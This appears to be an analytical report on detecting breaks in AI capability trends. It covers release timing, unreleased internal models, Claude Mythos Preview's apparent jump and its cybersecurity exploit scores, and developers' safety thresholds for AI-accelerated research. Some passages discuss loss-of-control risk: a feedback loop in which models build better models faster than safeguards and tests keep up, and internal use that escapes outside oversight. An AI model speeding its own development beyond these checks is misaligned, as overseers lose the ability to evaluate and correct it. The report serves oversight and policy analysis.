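γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. "Base" is what a model can do without reasoning training, "reasoning" is what that training adds, and each follows its own S-curve. The estimated midpoint was November 2024 for base and June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, growth looked exponential because reasoning began to improve just as the gains from larger models and more data were slowing.

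The two-curve forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, so we can't use earlier measurements to judge which forecast is better. After that date, METR's chart was also a poor test, because its task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Other measures don't show a plateau. The record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data followed a straight line on the ECI from September 2024 to June 2026, which corresponds to roughly exponential growth in time horizons. The data include no new record between then and 1 September, but that 12-week gap is shorter than the 15 weeks between the records set by o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

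On Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, the compute multiplier rose from 1.29 for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, with the Standard harness, doubled over roughly the same period. These results make a general plateau starting in July look unlikely, although they cover only a few months and measure different skills from METR's tasks.

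Growth could also slow without stopping. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that the pace will fall in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, the main method behind reasoning models) uses a sizable share of developers' compute and that share can no longer grow so quickly. If that happens, the acceleration of 2024 would have been a real slope change that lasted only a few years.

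Continued growth would not necessarily disprove the wider theory behind the two-curve model. Ge and colleagues show mathematically that multiplying several S-curves, each starting after the last, can keep growth close to exponential until the final one levels off. They predict a plateau only if no new breakthrough as important as reasoning arrives. If capabilities keep rising, a supporter of the theory can say that a third S-curve has begun. To make the theory testable, its supporters would have to specify in advance what would count as a breakthrough.

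## What do release dates and unreleased models hide?

The timing of releases can create a plateau or a jump on a chart of AI progress. Outsiders usually first see what a model can do when its developer releases it, so each release is one sample of progress that continues inside the company. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that progress looks discrete because laboratories launch models only every few weeks or months.

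Suppose a developer's capability grows by a steady 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the rate Epoch AI found for record-setting reasoning models. The public sees steps of 3.5 points if the developer releases its best model every quarter, but a step of 14 points if it releases once a year, even though the developer progresses at the same speed. Converting the steps into years of progress avoids mistaking the larger step for faster progress, because the lead over the trend is zero in both cases.

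### One score per interval

Two releases still can't show what happened between them. If capability grew at a rate r for an interval of length T and also jumped by J at some point, the observed gain G is

G = rT + J

One observed gain can't determine both the growth rate r and the jump size J. A gain of 14 points in a year fits steady growth of 14 points, growth of 6 points plus a jump of 8, or no growth plus a jump of 14. If capability never falls, the two scores show only that any jump was no larger than 14 points and that the fastest rate of progress was at least 14 points a year.

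When reasoning models arrived, the ECI frontier rose by 6.6 points in the 12 weeks between the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI's o1-mini in September. Growth at the earlier rate of about 6 points a year accounts for 1.4 of those points. The rest could have been a sudden gain, or capability could have grown nearly five times as fast as usual for 12 weeks. OpenAI may also have made some of the gain before June without releasing a model that showed it.

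More frequent releases make a jump easier to see. The table adds a jump of 3.5 points to steady growth of 14 points a year.

| Time between releases | Normal step | Step that includes the jump | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 points | 4.7 points | 4 |
| Three months | 3.5 points | 7 points | 2 |
| One year | 14 points | 17.5 points | 1.25 |

This only helps if the scores are precise enough. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. An error of about 3 points either way is larger than a normal monthly step and nearly as large as a quarterly one.

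### Four ways to prepare the data

Before fitting a trend, an analyst has to turn irregular releases into a series. Epoch AI did this in four ways when it compared curves for recent AI progress.

| Data | Main benefit | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Records only: each model that beat every earlier one | Leaves out weaker and cheaper models | Favours lucky scores, and gives busy periods more weight |
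| Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Keeps flagship models that set no record | Depends on how companies name their models |
| Best score so far, carried forward to each day | Gives each day equal weight | Shows no progress between records |
| A straight line between records, read off each day | Stops frequent releases from looking like fast progress | Makes sudden gains look gradual |

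Carrying the best score forward can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. If a developer improves steadily by 14 points a year and releases a model once a year, the public score matches its capability on release day and is almost 14 points behind just before the next release, so the average gap is 7 points. With quarterly releases, the average gap is 1.75 points. Switching from yearly to quarterly releases therefore raises the average public score by 5.25 points, or four and a half months of progress, even though the developer isn't improving any faster.

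Drawing a line between records removes this effect, but it requires knowing the next record. On 1 March 2025 the best public score was o1's 142.7. Interpolating between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google DeepMind released later that month, gives 144.1 for that day. This method is reasonable for studying past growth, but nobody could have used it in early March to detect a break. It would also hide any jump between the two releases.

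Both daily methods produce many data points from few tests. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, so carrying its score forward gives 352 identical points from one model. A statistical test that treated these points as independent would greatly overstate the certainty of its results. To check whether its ranking of curves was stable, Epoch AI removed a continuous tenth of the daily series at a time instead of single days.

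Epoch AI found an acceleration with all four methods, so more frequent releases probably don't explain it. But all four date a model by its release, so none corrects for a change in how long developers wait before releasing a model.

### Combining the laboratories

Most charts of the frontier combine all developers' models, which makes progress look smoother. Suppose four equally capable developers each improve steadily by 14 points a year and release one model a year, with the releases spaced three months apart. Each developer's models improve in yearly steps of 14 points, while the combined frontier rises by 3.5 points a quarter.

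In Epoch AI's count, 17 models led the ECI between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is 1.9 points. Epoch AI counts any rise in the central estimate as a new leader, regardless of how uncertain the scores are.

The leading model can change without a new release. In one edition of Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00. In the September 2026 edition, after Epoch AI had re-estimated the index, Claude Fable 5 led by 162.48 to 161.71.

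The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times. The September edition also has 17 records after GPT-4, but only nine moved the lead to a different developer. In the other eight, one OpenAI model replaced another. Rapid turnover therefore reflects both competition and how often a single company releases models.

The Decoder offered two explanations for GPT-4's long lead: GPT-4 was an outlier, and competition was weaker then. Epoch AI's data weakly support the first. GPT-4 scored about 3 points above the line that Epoch AI later fitted through the record scores of non-reasoning models, which is roughly six months of progress at those models' rate. But the line is within GPT-4's 90% interval (120.8 to 130.1).

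Combining developers can also hide a large step by one of them. Claude Fable 5 raised the industry's ECI record by only 0.8 points, but it scored 4.8 points above Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. At the industry's rate, a 4.8-point gain would take about four months. Anthropic probably didn't make that progress in 12 days, since it already had Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with no ECI score.

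Adding developers can raise the frontier even if none of them improves faster. If their models' scores vary around a common level with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five will average about 1.2 points higher than the best of two.

Release gaps also complicate estimates of how far one developer is behind another. scaling01 describes matching the later model to the frontier model that scored just below it, to the one just above it, or to a fitted line. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026. Its lag is 161 days when matched to GPT-5.3 Codex, just below it, 133 days when matched to GPT-5.4 Pro, just above it, and about 156 days using Epoch AI's trend line. scaling01 prefers the fitted line, which is sensible for measuring a typical lag but would smooth over a real jump by the leader.

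### From having a model to showing it

OpenAI had GPT-4 for months before the public did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, training finished in August 2022, and the company then tested and improved the model until its release in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023) says the company spent six months making the model safer, and Fortune (2023) reported that the fine-tuning was also meant to make it easier to use. August is probably the better date for when OpenAI's training produced the underlying ability, while March is better for when outsiders could use the finished product.

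For later models, the date outside testers got access shows that the model existed by then. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these dates with help from Claude and checked some by hand. The table combines them with the dates from OpenAI and Epoch AI.

| Model | Earliest dated evidence | Release | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
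| o3 | OpenAI showed a preview, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Nearly 4 months |
| GPT-5 | METR received a test version, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK testing began, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research received a test version, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |

We can't conclude that delays have shrunk from seven months to 12 days, because the GPT-4 figure starts at the end of training, while the later ones start when outsiders got access. The developers could have had those later models for much longer. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that major models spend months inside their companies before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives a range of weeks to months and notes that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview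 internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Changing only o3's date changes the verdict on it. Epoch AI lists two dates for o3, the December preview and the April release, and uses the April date in its trend. On that date, o3 was 1.4 points above the trend line, or just over a month ahead. If we use the December date and keep the same line, o3 is 5.9 points above it, or about five months ahead, and outside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval. Neither date is quite right, because the ECI score is for the released o3, not the preview.

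Some models never enter such a series. OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came from a model it had not released. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, dated May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no ECI score. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it has no release date to plot. If a developer gains a steady 3.5 points a quarter but shelves one model, the public sees no progress for six months and then a jump of 7 points.

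### When the delay changes

A constant delay moves the public curve later without changing its slope. A changing delay does affect the slope. If capability grows at a rate r and the delay falls from d₁ to d₂ over a period T, then

public gain = r × (T + d₁ − d₂)

Suppose a developer's internal models improve by 14 points a year, and the delay before release falls from seven months to one month over a year. The public frontier then rises by 21 points in that year, which gives a slope ratio of 1.5 even though progress inside the developer did not accelerate.

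Shorter delays probably can't explain all of the acceleration that began in 2024. The record-setting reasoning models gained 14 points a year over 21 months. Even if delays had fallen by six months in that time, the underlying rate would have been about 11 points a year, well above the 6 points for non-reasoning models.

Longer testing would have the opposite effect. miclchen quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. If a developer extended its testing from one week to four, its next release might come three weeks later, and progress at the public frontier would seem to slow.

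A model doesn't always have a single release date. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by four companies, found that developers sometimes launched models later there or not at all. The British and American governments could therefore date the same capability change differently.

| Analysis | Date it uses |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ECI trends | Release |
| The charts in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Release |
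| Jaffe and Sherburn's test for a break in research judgement | Release |
| The estimates of o3's lead on ARC-AGI-1 | Announcement of the preview |
| The comparison of Mythos with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | The day METR published the result |

### Dated scores from inside the companies

The most direct remedy would be for developers to record their best internal model's scores on a fixed set of tests every month, using the same harness and inference budget. Analysts would also need the dates when training ended, employees began using the model, and the public got access. Monthly scores could not show the exact day of a jump, but its apparent size would no longer depend on the release schedule.

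Scores from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, could show whether an ability built up over weeks or appeared late in a training run. Costa gives the example of Pythia, a set of models with many published checkpoints and a fixed order of training data, and notes that frontier releases include nothing similar. Checkpoints are less useful for comparison with earlier released models, because a half-trained model has not had the later training that makes its abilities usable.

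Developers probably have some of these scores already. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies typically include evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. But a company's policy can allow wide internal use before the evaluations are complete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

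Companies have also set different conditions for internal safeguards. In the Future of Life Institute's *Internal Deployments* (2025), one developer reported managing internal and external deployments to the same standard for certain risks. OpenAI said that models at or approaching its "Critical" capability level would need additional safeguards during development, whether or not it released them. Neither commitment requires a company to publish the dates when its internal models improved.

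According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027) and the EU code all require developers to plan for the risks of using models internally and to write reports on their safeguards and the remaining risks. The researchers recommend a new report whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. These reports would at least show when each large internal advance happened, but they need not include scores that analysts can compare across companies.

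METR has shown that outsiders can examine unreleased models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about their pace of progress. METR assessed the companies during a fixed period instead of waiting for releases, which is close to the regular sampling that a test for discontinuity needs. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin considers this the first systematic outside study of its kind.

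The hidden lead may have been fairly short at that time. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary, states that METR found none of the internal models significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. If that is accurate, publicly documented models had roughly matched the internal ones within about two to three months. But developers can document a model publicly without releasing it, so the delay before release could be longer.

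The pilot's terms would make jumps harder to measure. Any company could withdraw without METR disclosing the withdrawal, and could redact or anonymise its information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies' capabilities. A company with an unexpectedly strong model might have the most reason to withdraw, so the published results could miss the changes that matter most. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a continuing process in which developers help produce public evidence, including on how much AI is speeding up their own research. It lists a second assessment for August to October 2026.

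### Secrecy and cost

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private. AI Frontiers argues for more oversight of internal models but also for protecting them from rivals, hackers and hostile governments. Competitors could learn from a dated score that a new method works before they have tried it. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore suggest that companies confidentially give regulators some information, mainly about insider threats.

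The same approach could work for capability scores. A developer could file dated scores with a regulator each month and publish them a year later. Analysts could then distinguish a jump from a long build-up in unreleased models, though too late to warn the public. The regulator could do so sooner if it had staff able to interpret the scores.

Repeated testing also costs money, which is why ARC Prize kept some old scores after changing its prompt. It takes time too, and outside testers can have too little even for a single model. miclchen reports that Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. Running a small, fixed test every month, and a full evaluation only after an unusual result, would cost less but could miss a jump in a skill the small test didn't cover.

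*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies could be transparent with governments about their internal systems in exchange for access to energy and help with security. That might persuade a company that is more worried about espionage than about embarrassing results, but someone independent would still need to check the scores if a jump could delay a profitable release.

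## Was Claude Mythos Preview a discontinuity?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave a limited group of partners access for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report that accompanied the model, describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier.

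### A bend in Anthropic's index

Anthropic measured the change with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI uses the same statistical method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Its data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect Anthropic's data to Epoch AI's, so a score of 159 on the AECI doesn't mean the same as 159 on the public index.

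To test for an acceleration, Anthropic takes each model's best score at any reasoning setting and drops the models that didn't beat Anthropic's previous record. It fits a line with one bend to the remaining scores and divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it. Anthropic put the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The table shows the rates for the bends that gave the lowest and highest ratios.

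| Breakpoint | Rate before | Rate after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.3 |

Mythos Preview is the only model after the breakpoint used to calculate the ratio of 4.3, so its score alone determines the slope of the later line, which spans 61 days.

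A bent line also has no way to represent a level jump, so it turns the jump into a steeper slope. If a model is J points above an old trend that rises by r points a year, and it comes T years after the breakpoint, then

slope ratio ≈ 1 + J / (rT)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and in the new model's system card it put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an old trend that rose 13.6 points a year. The formula then gives a ratio of 3.6 if the breakpoint is at Opus 4.6, 2.2 if it is at Opus 4.5, and 1.4 if it is a year before Mythos Preview. The jump is the same size in all three calculations, so a high ratio may only mean that the breakpoint was recent. Anthropic's own ratios differ somewhat because they come from a full fit to an earlier edition of the data.

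Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know whether later models would continue the steeper trend. It also found the size of the bend varied a lot when it changed the data and the method.

### Five months or eight?

The distance from the old trend is easier to interpret. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, which rose 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months (0.43 years) ahead of that trend.

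Another analyst concluded that Anthropic had made more than eight months of progress in two. The analyst multiplied the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by the slope ratio of 4.28 to get 8.6 months. That total includes the two months of progress expected under the old trend. The analyst also read a gain of about 8 points off Anthropic's chart, which gives a smaller figure.

| Method | Progress made in two months | Lead over the old trend |
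|---|---|---|
| Distance above the old line, plus two months | 7.1 months | 5.1 months |
| Slope ratio times two months | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Gain of 8 points, at 15.7 points a year | 6.1 months | 4.1 months |

The estimates of five and eight months seem to disagree mostly because one is a lead and the other is a total. The first method is the best of the three because it doesn't depend on fitting a slope to a single new model or reading scores off a chart.

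In June 2026, Anthropic estimated Mythos Preview's score at 158.91, with a 95% interval from 156.19 to 162.84. With the same margins of error, the 5.8-point lead could be from 3.1 to 9.7 points, or roughly three to nine months.

That interval is probably too narrow. Anthropic calculated it by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so their results differ less than results from entirely new benchmarks would. For a simple average, the spread between such subsets is only half the true standard error. If the errors were doubled, the lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a year. But some errors cancel out when Anthropic compares models on the same tests, so the lead may be more certain than that range suggests.

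The choice of benchmarks could also have raised or lowered the score, because different reasonable selections could emphasise the model's strengths or its weaknesses. Anthropic calls this choice its greatest uncertainty. It also found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

The size of the lead also depends slightly on which date is used. Anthropic employees could use an early version from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If earlier models were typically announced after the same delay, the lead is still five months. If their delay was only two weeks, the extra four weeks would make the lead about six months.

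### Time horizons and a training task

METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a wide interval. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The table extends Opus 4.6's horizon to the date Mythos Preview was announced, using two of the doubling times estimated from METR's data.

| Doubling time | Horizon if on trend | Horizon if five months ahead |
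|---|---|---|
| 129 days (trend since 2023) | 17 hours | 38 hours |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 19 hours | 64 hours |

METR's tasks at the time could only measure up to 16 hours. The result of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with all four values, so it neither confirms nor contradicts a five-month lead.

One of Anthropic's research tests shows no discontinuity. The task is to speed up the training of a small language model, and the score is the average speed-up. Anthropic later found that earlier runs had used different processors, which affected the scores, and repeated the test on one fixed setup.

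| Model | Release or announcement | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 6.6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30.8 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 60.8 times |

From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the speed-up doubled about every 58 days. The next doubling, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, took 62 days. The last gain is the largest in the table in ordinary units, at 30 points against 14 for the step before, but it is on trend when measured in doublings. This is only one task, but it is a useful check because it doesn't depend on how the AECI combines benchmarks.

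On a test of writing fast code for AI chips, results depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. With Anthropic's standard harness, Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster and Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times. An analyst who compared only the standard results would see a doubling in two months and miss that the older model could already do better with a different harness.

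### A much larger jump in cybersecurity

The evidence for a sudden change is better in cybersecurity. Anthropic tested whether models could exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's normal protections removed. Models could earn partial credit for a controlled crash or full credit for a working exploit. Anthropic gives these results for runs without safeguards:

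| Model | At least partial credit | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The table lists the models from weakest to strongest, although Mythos Preview came out before Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Mythos Preview looks like one more step in a fairly regular series when partial credit is given, but it scores 62 points above the next-best model when only working exploits count.

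For someone defending a browser, the all-or-nothing score is probably the better guide. But the test may make the improvement look broader than it was, because almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could use four different flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could use one.

Outside testers found a similar change in simulated network attacks. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert over ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial network, and the simulations lacked the active defences that many real networks have. The UK AI Security Institute also found that cyber capabilities rose above their earlier trend in spring 2026.

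A five-month lead in general ability is compatible with a much larger jump in exploitation. Every step of an exploit has to work, so small gains at each step compound. Mythos Preview could also have improved more in cybersecurity than in other areas.

### Anthropic's frontier and the industry's

The AECI trend covers only Anthropic's models. Ramez Naam and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, see little departure from trend when models from all laboratories are included. Mythos Preview has no public ECI score, so Naam used Claude to convert its AECI score to the public scale. The conversion is questionable, since at least one older model's score on his chart doesn't match its published score.

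We can roughly estimate Mythos Preview's score on the public index from later results. Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Claude Mythos 5, scored 162.5 on that index. On the AECI, Mythos Preview was 2.4 points below Mythos 5. If a point is worth about the same on both indexes, Mythos Preview would have scored about 160. Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting reasoning models reaches about 159 in early April 2026, so by this estimate Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of the industry trend.

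That estimate has an error of at least 3 points either way, but it supports Marcus and Naam more than it supports the idea of a five-month lead for the whole industry. A lead of that size would have required a public score of about 165.

Both results make sense if Anthropic's earlier trend was below the industry's. Opus 4.8, which stayed close to Anthropic's old trend, was about 3.5 points below Epoch AI's line, or three months behind. A jump of nearly six points would take Anthropic from behind the industry trend to slightly ahead of it.

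Competitors also caught up quickly, at least in general ability. When Fable 5 came out in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro held the public record, at 161.7. By the rough conversion, OpenAI had therefore matched or beaten Mythos Preview within nine weeks of its announcement. This comparison is weak evidence about cybersecurity, where the lead could have lasted longer.

People without special access saw the change later, because the Anthropic models available to them stayed near the old trend until June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 but fell short of Mythos Preview.

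### A bigger model or a better method?

Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that it was about 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's total computing capacity. That is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend in training compute. It could still be a large increase for Anthropic, but outsiders don't have reliable figures for its previous models either.

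A fairly modest increase could account for the whole lead. On the original scale used by Ho and colleagues, five months of frontier progress is about 0.23 points. Their average estimate of the benefit of compute is 0.168 points per unit of ln(compute), so the increase needed is

e^(0.23 / 0.168) ≈ 4

Anthropic could therefore have gained five months by using four times as much compute as its trend predicts. With the other values Ho and colleagues obtained, the figure ranges from about three to seven. Outsiders' guesses are far too imprecise to show whether compute explains the jump.

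Inference compute is also uncontrolled, since Anthropic uses each model's best score at any reasoning setting.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size. His main evidence is that Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old trend. That fits his explanation, but Opus 4.7 would also be on the old trend if the lead came from a new training method that Anthropic had not yet used for its Opus models.

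Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Partly for this reason, Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled its pace of progress, a threshold in its safety policy. It did not publish the details of the advances but shared some of them with outside reviewers. It conceded that its most direct evidence was the hardest to substantiate in public.

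Anthropic's staff know far more about the model's development than outsiders do, but the company has an interest in the answer, because crossing the threshold would bring further obligations. Outsiders can only check the claim indirectly, by comparing later models with the old trend. If one research advance or one increase in size caused the gain, later models should keep it but improve at about the old rate. If AI was speeding up research, with each model helping to build a better one, their lead over the old trend should keep growing.

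### Did the lead last?

The next two Opus models stayed close to the old line. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above it, or about a month ahead. Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 at 155.5 and Mythos Preview at 158.3 on the same 11 evaluations. Opus 4.8's score also puts it about a month ahead of the line.

Neither model beat Mythos Preview, so to see what happened to Anthropic's frontier we need the models that matched or exceeded it. The leads in the table assume that the old trend continued at 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Anthropic recalculates the index for each edition, so differences of a point or so may not mean anything.

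| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI | 95% interval | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 | 5.1 months |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 5.1 months |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 4.4 months |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | 3.0 months |

Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview nine weeks later, almost exactly the gain expected at the old rate. Anthropic concluded that the trend had shifted up without getting steeper. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance.

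Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend, and that its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. Anthropic had therefore matched Mythos Preview's result in its Opus line within four months. This is some evidence that size wasn't the whole explanation for Mythos Preview's advantage, although Anthropic could have made Opus 5 larger or trained it on a bigger model's outputs.

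Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as roughly on the same trend as its models since Mythos Preview. The central estimates suggest that the lead had shrunk to about three months by September. But the intervals are so wide that the lead could equally have stayed the same or grown, and a shortage of hard benchmarks could have hidden recent improvement.

Anthropic also had a stronger model, "Model 2", that it used only internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that it scored 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5, a little over a month of progress. Anthropic said Model 2 was not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. thezvi suspects the AECI understates Model 2, which did much better on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

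Up to September, the AECI results fit a single jump in level better than a lasting acceleration. Later evidence from other measures is less favourable to that view. Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, did much better than Opus 5 on Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research judgement, but this is one specialised benchmark and doesn't give an AECI score for Opus 5.5.

METR's November estimate, a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025, is harder to reconcile with a single jump. If METR's index behaves like the AECI, a single jump the size of Mythos Preview's would produce a slope ratio of only about 1.4 or 1.5 over 13 months, depending on how the line is fitted. The bottom of METR's interval is 1.5, so some of the acceleration probably came from other models. The faster period began months before Mythos Preview was announced, so the estimate doesn't establish that the model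 caused the faster progress.

### The verdict by criterion

The criterion proposed for the invented series required a system to stay well above the old trend for a year. For Mythos Preview, that year ends in April 2027, so the table's verdicts are provisional. The table also covers expectations. The main evidence on these is that in May, Mythos Preview passed the public's year-end forecast for METR's 80% horizon and nearly reached the experts' forecast.

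| Criterion | Main result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Level jump from Anthropic's own trend | About five months ahead, with a wide margin of error | Probably yes |
| Level jump from the industry's trend | Under a month ahead, by a rough conversion | No clear jump |
| AI Impacts' ten-year threshold | Five months | No |
| Slope change at Anthropic | No further acceleration on the AECI by September, but a ratio of 1.9 in METR's November estimate | Likely, but not established by Mythos Preview alone |
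| Gain beyond added training compute | Compute undisclosed, and a fourfold increase could explain the lead | Unknown |
| METR's 50% time horizon | At least 16 hours | Unknown |
| Departure from expectations | Close to the experts' year-end forecast by May | Earlier than expected, but the surprise can't be calculated |
| Sudden change in consequences | Working Firefox exploits in 71% of runs, far more than any earlier Claude model | Yes, in cybersecurity |

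## How do AI developers turn trend breaks into safety thresholds?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. METR's estimate is close to that: it found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The main concern is a feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one, until progress outruns the defences and safety tests that people have prepared.

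### What the companies wrote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives two ways for a model to reach the threshold. The first is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as double the baseline rate. For the second, it must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

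Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, at double the rate it grows 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold, because growth compounds.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the other two companies' wording. OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a model to cause a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to do so "sustainably for several months". Google DeepMind describes a model that has helped accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

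| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Progress without significant help from AI | Progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
| Multiple | 2 | 5 | Not specified |
| Duration | One year, observed or expected | Several months | Not specified |
| Must AI be the cause? | Plausibly, to a substantial degree | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's baseline year is awkward because it contains the breakpoint Epoch AI found in the industry's progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five times the rate before the break is about 42 points a year, and five times the rate after it is about 78.

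The twofold and fivefold thresholds are closer than they look. Progress beyond the baseline equals the multiple minus one, times the duration:

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months of extra progress

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months of extra progress

Anterola and colleagues derive this equivalence by taking "several months" to mean three months and assuming that both companies have the same baseline rate. If it means six months, OpenAI's threshold allows 24 months of extra progress. The fivefold figure may not last, because *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

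Reaching Anthropic's threshold would not automatically stop development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. These include ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development work, and outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

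### How Anthropic applied its test

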